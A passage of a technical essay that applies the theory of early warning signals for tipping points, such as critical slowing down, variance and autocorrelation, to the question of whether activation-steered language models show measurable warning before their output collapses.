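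They then computed the statistics in a rolling window of 485 points, half the series, moving it forward one point at a time. Each position gave one value each for autocorrelation, standard deviation and skewness, a measure of lopsidedness. A long window gives steadier estimates but mixes conditions far from the fold with conditions close to it.

Researchers usually compute Kendall's τ to measure whether a statistic rises over a sequence. It is the number of pairs of values in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For the sequence 0.37, 0.41, 0.39, 0.50, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. A sequence that only rises has τ = 1. In the simulated data, the autocorrelation of the detrended series had a τ of 0.944.

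A high τ can arise by chance. Neighboring windows share 484 of their 485 points, so the statistics drift slowly even in a system that isn't changing, and a long upward drift produces a high τ. To test for this, Dakos and colleagues fitted a linear model with constant parameters to the detrended data, used it to generate 1,000 surrogate series of the same length, and computed τ for each. On average, the surrogates have the same autocorrelation as the real series, but the model that generates them doesn't approach a fold. The P value is the share of surrogates with a τ at least as high as the real one.

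P was 0.001 or less for autocorrelation, but the standard deviation (0.073) and skewness (0.8) missed the conventional threshold of 0.05, even though the series had 970 points, a known fold and a steady approach to it. The analysis also stopped right before a collapse whose date was already known, which nobody can do in real time. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports that error rates can be severe even under favorable assumptions.

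The last step is to repeat the analysis with other window lengths and filter widths. In the simulated data, autocorrelation rose with every combination. In real data, the direction of the trend can depend on these choices. Lenton and colleagues analyzed 132 data points from a Greenland ice core, covering the millennia before an abrupt warming near the end of the last ice age. Autocorrelation trended upward with some combinations and downward with others, so a researcher who tried only one could have reported either result in good faith.

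### Skewness, flickering and deliberate pushes

Skewness, unlike the two main indicators, arises because the pull back toward the stable state is uneven. Near a fold, the unstable state lies on one side of the stable one, and the pull is weaker on that side. At μ = 0.0625, the restoring rate is 0.14 for a displacement of 0.2 away from the unstable state, but only 0.06 for the same displacement toward it. The system therefore spends longer on the side of the unstable state, and its distribution grows a longer tail there. Skewness rises or falls depending on which side that is, so an observer who does not know the direction of the coming change has to watch for both.

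Stronger disturbances can make a system with two stable states jump between them long before either one disappears, which ecologists call flickering. Dakos and colleagues simulated flickering with the same harvesting model, using larger shocks and ten times as many steps. After about step 2,000, the population collapsed more and more often and stayed collapsed for longer. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then declined, although the system was still moving toward permanent collapse. It declined because the jumps contribute p(1 − p)d² to the variance, where p is the share of time the system spends in one state and d is the distance between the two states. This contribution is largest when the system splits its time evenly and shrinks as the new state takes over. A monitor that waited for the variance to peak would therefore give no warning until the old state was becoming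 rare.

A histogram with two humps is a better sign of flickering than any single number. But by the time the second hump appears, the system has already entered the state that the warning was meant to prevent. That may be acceptable where entering the state briefly does little harm, as in many lakes.

Pushing the system and timing its return is the most direct test, because it measures k without assuming anything about the natural shocks. If a displacement shrinks from y₀ to y₁ in time t, then k = ln(y₀/y₁)/t. Scheffer and colleagues point out that the pushes can be very small, so the test need not endanger the system. They must also be small for the formula to hold. At μ = 0.0025, after a push that covers nine tenths of the distance to the unstable state, the system initially recovers at a tenth of the speed the formula predicts, and after one that goes past the unstable state, it never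 recovers.

Such experiments are easiest on something that a researcher can reset and run again, as is the case with a language model.

### Three ways to tip

All of this assumes the system changes state because a bifurcation is approaching. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three mechanisms, and the fold equation can illustrate each.

In bifurcation-induced tipping, μ falls slowly to zero and the stable state vanishes. The theory of critical slowing down describes this case.

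In noise-induced tipping, the system can tip without any change in μ. If μ stays at 0.25, the unstable state lies one unit below the stable one. Eventually an unusually large shock, or a run of shocks in the same direction, pushes x past the unstable state, and x does not return. Until then, the autocorrelation still averages 0.37. Ashwin and colleagues describe such events as intrinsically unpredictable, although an observer who knows both the recovery rate and the size of the shocks could still judge how vulnerable the system is.

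Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. Let the stable state itself move, as in

dx/dt = μ − (x − λ)²

with λ rising at a constant speed r. If someone froze λ at any moment, there would be a stable state at λ + √μ with a recovery rate of 2√μ, the same as always. But x has to chase a moving target. The gap z = x − λ obeys dz/dt = (μ − r) − z², so it has a resting value only if r is smaller than μ. With μ = 0.25 and r = 0.2, x lags behind but keeps up. With r = 0.3 it falls further and further back until it crosses the unstable state. In a simple climate model, Ashwin and colleagues found a similar critical speed. When they changed two of its parameters at a rate of 0.18 per year the temperature recovered, and at 0.19 it ran away.

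No stable state disappears or weakens in this case either, so there is no general reason to expect the indicators to rise. Steady drift is a partial exception. In a frame that moves with λ, the equation is the earlier fold with μ − r in place of μ, and Ashwin and colleagues suggest that similar methods might work there.

The mechanisms often combine. A noisy system approaching a fold usually jumps before reaching it, and larger noise makes it jump earlier, leaving less time for the indicators to rise. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) lists four time scales that determine whether a useful warning is possible: the time left until the threshold, the speed of the approach, the length of the record needed to detect a significant change, and the typical time before noise alone pushes the system out of its state. It describes the conditions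 for a useful warning as only marginally met for the Atlantic circulation, which has about 150 years of indirect observations.

The fold equation illustrates the conflict between these time scales. Suppose μ has reached 0.0625 and falls by 0.001 per unit of time. The fold is then 62.5 units away, and a window of 50 points at unit intervals takes up four fifths of the remaining time. During that window k falls from 0.5 to about 0.22, so the measurement spans a range of recovery rates. Slower drift would solve the problem, and in a steering experiment the researcher controls the drift and can hold α fixed for as long as the measurements take.

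### Forecasting from variance alone

A high τ shows that a statistic has been rising, but not whether the rise leads to a bifurcation or how far away that bifurcation is. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) addresses both questions with TIPMOC, a method based on the shape of the rise.

The shape comes from the theory above. If small shocks arrive continuously instead of once per unit of time, the variance is σ²/(2k), which is inversely proportional to the recovery rate. Near a fold, k shrinks with the square root of the distance, so the variance grows as one over that square root. Cutting the distance by a factor of 100 raises the variance tenfold. Near a transcritical bifurcation, or a Hopf bifurcation (where a steady state gives way to oscillation), it grows as one over the distance itself. In each case the variance follows a curve that shoots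 up toward infinity at the bifurcation:

V(u) = a · (u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

Here u is the parameter being raised, u_c is its value at the bifurcation, and γ is 1/2 for a fold and 1 for the other two. Autocorrelation can't be used this way because it never exceeds 1.

Masuda holds u fixed at each of up to 50 successive values and computes the variance of 100 widely spaced samples. From the eighth value onward, TIPMOC fits the curve and a straight line to all the variances so far. It compares the two fits using the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters (the curve has four, the line two). When the curve's score is better than the line's by at least 10 points at three successive values of u, the method raises an alarm and reports the fitted u_c as its forecast.

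In one run of a system with two stable states and a fold at u = 3.079, the alarm came at u = 2.702 and the forecast put the fold at u = 3.185. Masuda then simulated several systems 100 times each. In the last column below, a forecast counts as close if it missed by at most a tenth of the distance between the starting value and the true bifurcation.

| Simulated system | Bifurcation ahead? | Mean τ | Runs with an alarm | Close forecasts |
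|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stable states | yes | 0.78 | 100% | 70% |
| The same, with uneven steps and correlated noise | yes | 0.84 | 99% | 32% |
| Harvested population | yes | 0.68 | 99% | 91% |
| Consumer and resource | yes | 0.74 | 100% | 21% |
| Variance that rises in a straight line | no | 0.87 | 0% | – |
| Harvested population without a fold | no | 0.43 | 0% | – |

The system with the highest τ in the table has no bifurcation. Its x returns to zero at a rate of 1/u, so recovery slows as u rises, but the rate falls from 100 to 0.5 and never gets near zero. Anyone relying on τ would have warned of a change in this system with more confidence than in any of the systems that were about to change, while TIPMOC gave no warning for it.

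Forecasts of where the tipping point lies are much less reliable than the alarms. Early alarms tend to come with an estimate of u_c that is too low. With correlated noise, the forecasts for the fold at 3.079 had a standard deviation of 3.86, so they are useless for judging how much further the parameter can go.

The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence, because one of the two harmless systems has a variance that grows linearly, which is exactly the alternative that TIPMOC tests against. A harder test would be a variance that accelerates for an unrelated reason, for example because the shocks grow with the square of u. The curve is flexible enough to fit such a rise, and it would probably fit better than the straight line even though no state was losing stability. Masuda did not test this case, and did not apply the method to measurements from any real system, citing the limited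 experimental evidence that variance diverges near tipping points.

The method nevertheless suits an experiment in which someone sets the parameter by hand. It requires no detrending or overlapping windows, and it keeps the passage of time separate from changes in conditions. However, it needs up to 5,000 samples per sweep. The variance of 100 independent samples has a relative standard error of about 14%, so with far fewer samples per setting, noise would obscure the curve that the method has to detect.

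Other researchers have replaced hand-picked statistics with neural networks trained on simulated bifurcations. Zhuge and colleagues' network predicts where the tipping point lies from the histories of one variable and the parameter, with an average error of about 9% on simulated series from ecology and climate models. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) introduces TipPFN, a network trained on about 3.7 million simulated tasks to estimate how much of the distance to a bifurcation remains. It can also take a few earlier episodes from the same system as examples. Averaged over 14 test systems from climate science, engineering and biology, TipPFN detected transitions earlier and more accurately than variance, autocorrelation and earlier neural networks did. However, its training systems all evolve continuously in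 time under random shocks and come from three families of bifurcation. A system without that structure would fall outside both the network's training and the theory behind the simpler statistics.

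## Whether a steered model has stable states that can be lost

The indicators measure how quickly a system returns to a stable state, so they only apply to systems that have one. A single forward pass, meaning one run of the model from its input to a next-token distribution, doesn't seem to have one. The activation goes through each block only once, which is not long enough to settle into a state whose stability could weaken. For a given prompt, each steering strength α produces exactly one result, regardless of which strengths the researcher tried before.

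The result also changes smoothly with α. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, points out that normalization, attention and the other operations in these models are all smooth functions. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they send each token through only a few parts of a layer, and the output can jump, with no slowing beforehand, when the choice of parts changes.

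A smooth function can still change sharply when its input changes slightly. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, computed the second derivatives of a behavioral loss with respect to the steering vector, which show how sharply the response bends in each direction. Pushing along the most sharply curved directions reversed the intended behavior in all 36 conditions they tested, with failure rates of 53% to 100%. This fragility, like the steepness of a logistic curve, does not indicate that a stable state is disappearing.

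Two serious replies to this objection are to treat the layers as successive moments in time and to look at the loop in which a model's output becomes part of its input.

### Basins across layers

Small changes to an activation often fade as it passes through later layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026) rotated activations at an early layer by increasing angles and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. In six models, the effect stayed small at first and then grew. The models damped changes less along directions that represent a concept, such as wealth or gender, than along mixtures of two such directions. For one pair in Gemma 2 9B, their fitted formula implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 6% larger for the same effect. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately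 Correct Each Other*, 2026) found that adjacent layers cancel part of each other's output, and they suggest this helps explain why steering takes such large pushes.

Finlayson and colleagues mapped this resistance with circular probes. They took an activation x and a direction u at right angles to it, and drew a circle through x around the origin:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and θ is the angle from x. Every point on the circle has the same norm, so only the direction varies. They then passed these points through several layers and computed how fast the output changes as θ increases. A basin is a range of angles between two peaks where this speed is low, so the layers map nearby activations closer together than they do on either side.

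Speed usually peaks between two activations from real text, and this peak acts as a barrier. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance tend to share one basin. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly (AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The barriers are therefore specific to activations from real text.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, probes along the refusal direction often found two basins, one containing activations from compliant replies and the other activations from refusals. When the researchers pushed only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin, later tokens tended to land there too, without being pushed. The model settling into a new stable state could explain this, but so could the text, because later positions can attend to the first one and the opening words of a refusal make further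 refusal more likely.

The language experiments tested whether the basins are useful for steering. Probes through Llama's layers 16 to 19 showed separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, and the English basin covered by far the widest angle. If steering works by moving an activation from one basin to the next, a fixed strength will sometimes fall short and sometimes overshoot. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose α separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the point of lowest speed in the next basin. The method needs no tuning except in the under 0.5% of cases where it finds no second basin and uses a tuned strength instead. They compared it with fixed strengths on 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia, the source they had used for tuning, and 10,000 tokens of other web text. The table gives the share of most probable next tokens in each script.

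| How α is chosen | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web text | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.2% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Next basin | 10.6% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best α for each token, known afterwards | 4.4% | 3.9% | 82.4% |

Aiming for the basin closed 37% of the gap between the tuned strength and the best possible strength on unfamiliar text, but only 9% on Wikipedia. So a basin's position does help identify the right strength, and it helps more where tuning works poorly. However, the test covers only one next token at a time, so it does not show whether a long reply would stay coherent.

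### What a basin lacks

A basin across layers resembles an attractor in time, which is a state or cycle that a system settles into from nearby starting points. Both draw neighboring points together, and both have edges beyond which the outcome is different. But a marble in a bowl follows the same rule at every moment, whereas each layer of a language model has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step. *Chaos in reason* (2026) therefore calls the layer-by-layer map non-autonomous. There are also only a few dozen steps, so an activation never has time to settle, and no single recovery rate describes how it would.

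Not all models correct disturbances with depth. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) altered the input text in six ways and tracked how far the activations diverged from their normal course. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, between 21% and 60% of the initial divergence had disappeared by the last layer. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 7B, the divergence grew with depth and almost none of it disappeared, except when words were swapped for homophones. Altering the text is different from rotating an activation, which may be why models of the same families show plateaus in the rotation experiment and growing errors in this one.

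The bigger gap in the analogy is that α moves the activation, whereas the parameter at a fold changes the landscape until the stable state disappears. Steering at one layer leaves the later layers unchanged, so any stable state they create still exists after the activation has been pushed out of it. This gives no reason to expect slower recovery. Variance might still rise, because the high speed near a barrier magnifies small differences between inputs. The rise could usefully warn that a barrier is near, though not that a stable state is disappearing. There would be no particular reason to expect autocorrelation to rise with it.

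### A loop that does have bifurcations

A model generates a reply in a loop, and steering adds the same vector αv at every step. This makes α part of the loop's update rule, so changing α can create or destroy stable states.

Jones studied a simplified loop in which this can be checked exactly. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Instead of choosing one token, Jones's loop feeds back the average of all the embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

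xₙ₊₁ = Σᵢ pᵢ(xₙ) · eᵢ

where eᵢ is the embedding of token i and pᵢ its probability. If "it" has a probability of 0.6 and "there" 0.4, the next input lies between the two embeddings, slightly nearer to "it". The prompt stays fixed, and each new average replaces the last one, so the text never gets longer. Two parameters control the loop. One is α, here a fraction of the typical residual norm. The other is the temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax, so that a higher T evens out the probabilities.

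Most of the detailed work used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, steered at layer 12 of 24 along the difference between eight philosophical sentences and eight mundane ones. The pushes were small, at most 12% of the residual norm in the scans. Depending on α and T, the loop either settled into a cycle, which appears as repeating text, or became chaotic, so that trajectories from two nearly identical starting points drifted apart.

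One of the cycles reads "is it is it". At T ≈ 0.77, it is stable until the steering strength α reaches 0.0628, where it meets an unstable cycle and both disappear. This is a true fold in a complete language model, with α as the control parameter. It satisfies the second premise, although nobody uses the system in quite this form to write replies.

The same settings can also support two outcomes. Jones mapped one region of 49,152 combinations of α and T eight times. One map always started from the same state, and three used other starting states. To look for hysteresis, the remaining four moved across the region step by step, each time starting from the state the loop had just reached. Jones found two different families of text at 9,675 combinations, about a fifth of the total. Jones also proved with interval arithmetic (computation with guaranteed error bounds) that one two-token cycle and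 one three-token cycle are both stable at identical settings.

Because stable states can coexist, an abrupt change in text as α rises does not necessarily mean that a state has vanished, even in a loop with proven stable states. Jones examined eight places where the text reached from the fixed start switched from one family to the other. At two of them, a family ended. At two others, both families survived on either side, and the fixed start had crossed from one basin of attraction into the other. The remaining four were unresolved.

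The study also traces where steering's effect on stability comes from. In this model, the factor by which one step stretches a small difference splits into three parts:

(1/T) · C · J

J is the response of the network's final hidden state to its input. C is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token distribution, which is large when several quite different tokens compete. With two possible tokens, one of which has probability p, C is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. Jones compared chaotic settings with nearly unsteered ones at the same temperatures. In the chaotic settings, the conversion from hidden state to averaged embedding stretched differences about 13 times as much per step, while the network's own contribution hardly differed.

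Steering in this loop therefore adds instability mainly by creating near-ties between possible next tokens, which let greedy decoding turn a small change in probability into different text. The result is less clear in a 7-billion-parameter model, where the corresponding effect could have been zero. The effect also isn't specific to philosophy, because random vectors of the same length made at least as much of the tested region chaotic.

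### Slowing before a fold, delay after it

Each repetition of a cycle multiplies a small displacement from it by a fixed number, called the multiplier. Critical slowing down here means the multiplier rises toward 1, the value it reaches at the fold.

Just past the fold, the cycle no longer exists, but the loop still moves very slowly through the place where it used to be. Physicists call this slowdown a bottleneck. Jones computed two coefficients of the fold from the network's derivatives, and these determine both the bottleneck and the effect described above. The second column of the table shows values calculated from those coefficients, and the third shows what Jones measured on the network.

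| Distance of α from the fold | Before the fold: repetitions to halve a displacement | After the fold: repetitions to pass the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.8 | 14 |
| 0.00003 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 0.00001 | 9.5 | 71 |
| 0.000003 | 18 | 144 |

The second column is the early warning. The third comes too late to be one and can mislead. A researcher who sets α 0.00001 past the fold would see "is it" repeat about 70 times and could easily conclude that the cycle was stable.

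The warning also appears only very close to the critical strength. At a distance of 0.0001, which is 0.16% of the critical strength, a displacement still halves in fewer than three repetitions. A researcher raising α in steps of 1% would go from a cycle that recovers quickly to no cycle at all. To see the warning, they would need finer steps and would have to know roughly where to take them.

Jones tested the theory on four further folds, fixing each forecast of the passage time before running the trajectories. In 42 of 48 cases, the forecast was within one repetition of the measured time. The other six forecasts, all at the same fold, were too short by 3% to 5% or slightly more. These results are strong evidence that ordinary bifurcation theory describes the loop, but they don't support generic indicators, because the forecasts required the model's exact derivatives and a known fold position.

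Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, measured the slowing and the delay in much smaller networks that apply one block repeatedly. The theory relates the delay at a given distance past the fold to the multiplier at the same distance before it. For a passage that starts at the old stable state, it predicts that the delay times (1 − multiplier) approaches π. Across seven networks with a fold, the product was 3.146 ± 0.017.

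Kim trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Five developed a fold, one lost stability by beginning to oscillate, one kept its two stable states throughout the range tested, and three had only one stable state. All ten solved their task perfectly. If larger models vary in the same way, a researcher can't infer that a particular model has a fold from its good performance or from a fold in a similar model.

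### Where autocorrelation falls instead of rising

The cycles in Jones's loop can also lose stability by period-doubling, in which a cycle twice as long replaces the original. One three-token cycle, a blank line followed by "The existence", doubles to six steps, then twelve, and so on until the loop becomes chaotic. Jones located nine doublings, and the last measured ratio between their spacings was 4.6688, compared with a theoretical limit of 4.6692.

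At a period-doubling, the multiplier reaches −1. As the multiplier approaches −1, a displacement changes sign on every repetition and hardly shrinks, so a value above the average tends to be followed by one below it. If the loop is recorded once per repetition, the lag-1 autocorrelation falls toward −1. A multiplier of −0.9 gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.9 and a lag-2 autocorrelation of 0.81. The variance is σ²/(1 − 0.81), about 5.3 times that of a single shock, which is the same as for a multiplier of 0.9.

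*Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals* reports this pattern in a simulated population, where autocorrelation fell at lag 1 and rose at lag 2 before a period-doubling. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* gives the general rule that lag-1 autocorrelation rises if the approaching oscillation turns by less than 90 degrees per step and falls if it turns by more. Variance rose before all five kinds of bifurcation in that study.

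An alarm triggered only by rising autocorrelation would therefore miss a period-doubling. Watching for change in either direction is better, but autocorrelation can also fall because a cycle is becoming more stable. When a cycle appears at a fold and later doubles, its multiplier goes from near 1 to near −1, and the cycle becomes more stable over the first part of that range.

The printed text would be a poor signal to monitor. Jones found 182 chaotic cases among 1,400 along one line of settings with a different steering vector. In 65 of them, the most probable token followed an exactly repeating pattern for all 2,000 steps, while the token probabilities never repeated.

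### From the loop to ordinary generation

Jones states that ordinary generation is a different system. Its context grows with every token, so the model never receives the same input twice and the rule keeps changing. It also feeds back one definite token, which stays in the text permanently. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, changed one token during normal generation in three small models and let them continue. In all 32 trials with each model, the difference persisted to the end. A reply may return to its topic after a bad token, but its text still differs from what it would have been.

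Random sampling also makes slow movement near the fold harder to observe, apparently because the noise pushes the loop out of the region where it occurs. Close to the fold, Jones's loop stayed near the vanished cycle for an average of 120 steps. That fell to 7.8 steps when Jones replaced the full average with the mean of eight sampled tokens. With one token at a time, as in ordinary generation, such phases became rare.

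Jones also checked whether the state of the loop predicts anything about normal answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5 7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic. After adjustment for problem difficulty, the difference was 0.15 points in the other direction and indistinguishable from zero. In another test, slight steering switched the loop between chaotic and non-chaotic for 508 of 1,000 prompts, again with no clear effect on accuracy. These tests concern accuracy under slight steering, so they don't rule out a connection with collapse at high α, but they don't support one either.

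A bifurcation in an artificial loop can come from the way the loop is built rather than from the model. Vera Zúñiga arranged tokens in a ring and had a model repeatedly replace each one on the basis of its neighbors. As the temperature fell, the ring froze at a sharply defined point, which Vera Zúñiga measured to three decimal places and for months took to be a property of language models. The model's family and size didn't explain the effect, which disappeared when the ring was built differently. The evidence from Jones's loop is stronger, because chaos and repeating cycles occur in three model families and under every prompt tried. But the settings at which they occur vary greatly with the prompt. The chaotic settings under other prompts overlapped with those under the main prompt by only 1% to 37%, so a threshold found with one prompt would be of little use with another.

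Some models apply the same block repeatedly before producing each token. The objection about a single forward pass is weaker for these looped models, but most models that researchers steer are not looped. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) injected noise into several looped models. Designs that carry the hidden state forward from one pass to the next amplified the disturbance, while designs that re-read the input on each pass shrank it.

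In ordinary generation, repetition is the form of collapse that most resembles an attractor. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes repetition as generation entering a small set of contexts and staying there, and treats the risk of entering separately from the chance of remaining. Steering could therefore cause collapse even if coherent writing never loses its stability. Suppose steering raises the chance of entering such a trap from 0.1% to 1% per token. The share of 500-token replies that end up trapped would then rise from 39% to 99%. Collapse would increase steeply because a chance event had become more common. This is closer to noise-induced tipping than to a fold, so recovery need not slow beforehand.

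### Recovery while steering stays on

If coherent writing is a stable state, a reply that becomes incoherent should sometimes recover. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical matters while steering them toward something irrelevant. In one case, with the steering on throughout, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation, with a stray reference to a law of optics.

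Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart.

This percentage measures how many replies explicitly restarted while McKenzie and colleagues kept steering the model, which differs from resilience in ecology. *Tipping Cascades in a Multi-patch System with Noise and Spatial Coupling* explains that ecological resilience is the ability to tolerate disturbances, and that critical slowing down serves as a measure of it. Because the steering never stopped, the replies weren't returning to an undisturbed state. The percentage also doesn't measure how long a restart took, and it leaves out replies that drifted back to their topic without an explicit restart.

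The percentage of replies containing a restart was highest just below the steering strength at which first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100, and it fell at both weaker and stronger settings. Weak steering leaves the model little to recover from, and strong steering makes the text repetitive, so a low percentage could mean either that the model is safe or that it can no longer recover. Among replies that restarted, improvement was most common (83%) at a somewhat lower strength, which would fit a gradual loss of resilience. But there were only about 226 replies at each strength, and at most 2.7% contained a restart, so the 83% is based on about six replies.

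One control experiment comes closer to a proper test. The researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of an off-topic reply and had the model continue it with steering off. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts led to a better answer. With steering on, the comparable figures were 2% to 3% and about 50%. Reading the off-topic text is evidently enough to prompt a restart, and steering makes restarts both rarer and less likely to improve the answer.

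Whether the model stays on topic afterwards also depends partly on the text it is continuing. Under continued steering, replies with no helpful opening scored 8.7 for relevance, replies that followed an on-topic passage from an unsteered reply scored 30.4, and the model's own corrected text scored 54.5. About half of the improvement therefore comes from having relevant words to continue from. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from a process inside the model, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

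Switching steering off and on shows that steering impairs recovery, but two settings can't show whether recovery slows as collapse approaches. To test that, a researcher would keep steering on, insert the same short off-topic passage into replies at many closely spaced values of α, and count the tokens until each reply was back on topic. If the return time grew steadily as α neared the point of collapse, that would support the second premise. If it stayed flat until the text suddenly collapsed, the chance-entry account would look more likely.

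## Measuring the indicators on a steered model

No published study appears to have computed variance or lag-1 autocorrelation on a language model as steering strength rises. Jones came closest, but worked with an artificial loop and calculated its recovery rate from the network's exact derivatives instead of estimating it from fluctuations. The third premise, that a steered model fluctuates in a way that reveals slower recovery, is therefore still untested.

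Testing whether variance and autocorrelation warn of collapse in a steered model requires choosing a time axis, a quantity to record and a source of disturbances. These choices determine what the two indicators mean.

### Four possible series

Let h(t, l) be the residual stream at generated token t after layer l. A researcher can follow it from layer to layer or from token to token, and *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measures these two kinds of change separately. Alternatively, the researcher can give each reply a single score and compare scores between repeated replies at one steering strength or between the steps of a sweep.

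| Series | Source of noise | Does recovery have a meaning? | Usable indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in one forward pass | none, unless the researcher adds some | only loosely, since every layer applies a different rule | variance across prompts or added noise |
| Tokens in one reply | random choice of tokens | yes | variance and autocorrelation |
| Repeated replies at one α | random choice of tokens | no, since each reply starts afresh | variance |
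| Steps of a sweep | random choice of tokens | only if each step continues the text of the last | both, if the text carries over |

Repeated runs of the same prompt at the same α produce the same layer-by-layer vectors, apart from rounding. Autocorrelation across layers is nearly useless because the residual stream is a running sum, so neighboring layers have similar vectors whether or not perturbations decay. A running sum of 32 independent random numbers typically has a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.8, even though each number stays in the sum permanently.

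Whether a push fades across layers also depends on how it is measured. Jones followed the effect of a changed input token through several unsteered models and found that it grew with depth, as the residual stream itself does. The effect and the stream grew at about the same rate in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. In the versions with 70 billion or more, the effect grew more slowly than the stream, so it shrank in relative terms even as it grew in absolute terms. The relative measure is better because each block normalizes its input, but a single rate still doesn't describe the whole model. *Chaos in reason* reports that differences expand through the middle layers and contract in the last few.

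A simpler measurement avoids these problems. At each α, a researcher could rotate the activation by the same small angle just after the steered layer and record how much of the change reaches the last layer. The results are comparable because the later layers are identical at every α. They could show when the activation is nearing a barrier between the basins that Finlayson and colleagues mapped.

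Generated tokens come closest to what the theory assumes. Random sampling disturbs the reply at every token, each sampled token becomes part of the model's input, and a reply that drifts off topic can return to it. A single reply of 500 tokens also gives a standard error of about 0.04 for the autocorrelation, which is small enough to detect the rise from 0.37 to 0.61 that occurs over the first three quarters of the approach to a fold.

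But that calculation assumes a single recovery rate, and ordinary text doesn't have one. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, labeled each word of many generated texts with its part of speech. At a temperature of 1, the correlation between proper nouns fell roughly as the distance between them to the power −0.2, so the distance has to grow 32-fold for the correlation to halve. In a first-order autoregressive process with an autocorrelation of 0.61, the correlation halves every 1.4 steps. A monitor that uses the simple formula would therefore detect long memory even in healthy text.

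Collapse also interferes with the measurement. Some steered replies break off early, so the most degraded replies give the shortest series. Excluding them for being too short would remove the cases the monitor is supposed to catch.

Repeated replies to the same prompt are independent, so their lag-1 autocorrelation is zero on average, however close the model is to collapse. Pooling replies from several prompts can produce a high autocorrelation if they are listed prompt by prompt. Suppose that, at some steering strength, half of 50 prompts always collapse and the other half never do. If a researcher lists 32 replies to the first prompt, then 32 to the second and so on, the lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.97 solely because of the order of the list.

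Greedy decoding removes sampling noise but leaves small, poorly controlled rounding errors. These errors vary because graphics processors add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they handle together. When Jones changed only the batch size, from 16 prompts to 8, Qwen2.5-7B gave different greedy answers to 2.3% of 256 school math problems. In Jones's artificial loop, regrouping the runs changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic cases and in 7 of 192 periodic ones. Rounding could therefore serve as a natural source of tiny disturbances, but a researcher who changes the batch layout along with α will mix up the two effects.

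The last series takes one score from each step of a sweep. In an ordinary sweep nothing passes from one step to the next, so there is nothing to recover from, yet the autocorrelation is high because neighboring points on a smooth curve are alike. Take a behavior with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(α − 0.5)))

and record p at 21 strengths from 0 to 1. The lag-1 autocorrelation of these values is 0.92, without any noise or memory. A rolling window would also show variance climbing as it reached the steep part. Subtracting the trend, as Dakos and colleagues do, helps only if the smoothed curve follows the steep part closely, and with few steps it can't do so without also absorbing the fluctuations.

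### Which quantity to record

Even with tokens as the time axis, each step produces thousands of numbers that could be measured. The printed words are a poor choice because they can repeat exactly while the underlying probabilities change. Distances between single hidden states aren't much better. *Chaos in reason* found them noisy and poorly correlated with differences in meaning.

The logarithm of the largest next-token probability is a more promising candidate. In a chaotic stretch of Jones's loop, three successive values were nearly enough to reconstruct the loop's state, with 3.4% false neighbors (states that look close in the reconstruction but are not). This measure is harder to interpret in ordinary text, because the probability also depends on grammar and set phrases. It is high after "once upon a" and low at the start of a sentence, whatever α is. A researcher would have to average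 over stretches of text or compare each reply with unsteered replies to the same prompt.

Measuring a badly chosen quantity can hide a real slowdown. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) keeps the same fold and varies only how the system is recorded and the type of noise driving it. These changes considerably alter the strength and timing of the indicators, and stable motion in other directions can mask the rise in both variance and autocorrelation.

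The normalization step in Kim's looped networks subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so adding the same number to every entry doesn't change what the block computes. Kim proved that a push in this direction fades by the same fixed factor in every state and at every setting of the control parameter. A researcher who pushed in this direction would measure a constant recovery rate right up to the fold.

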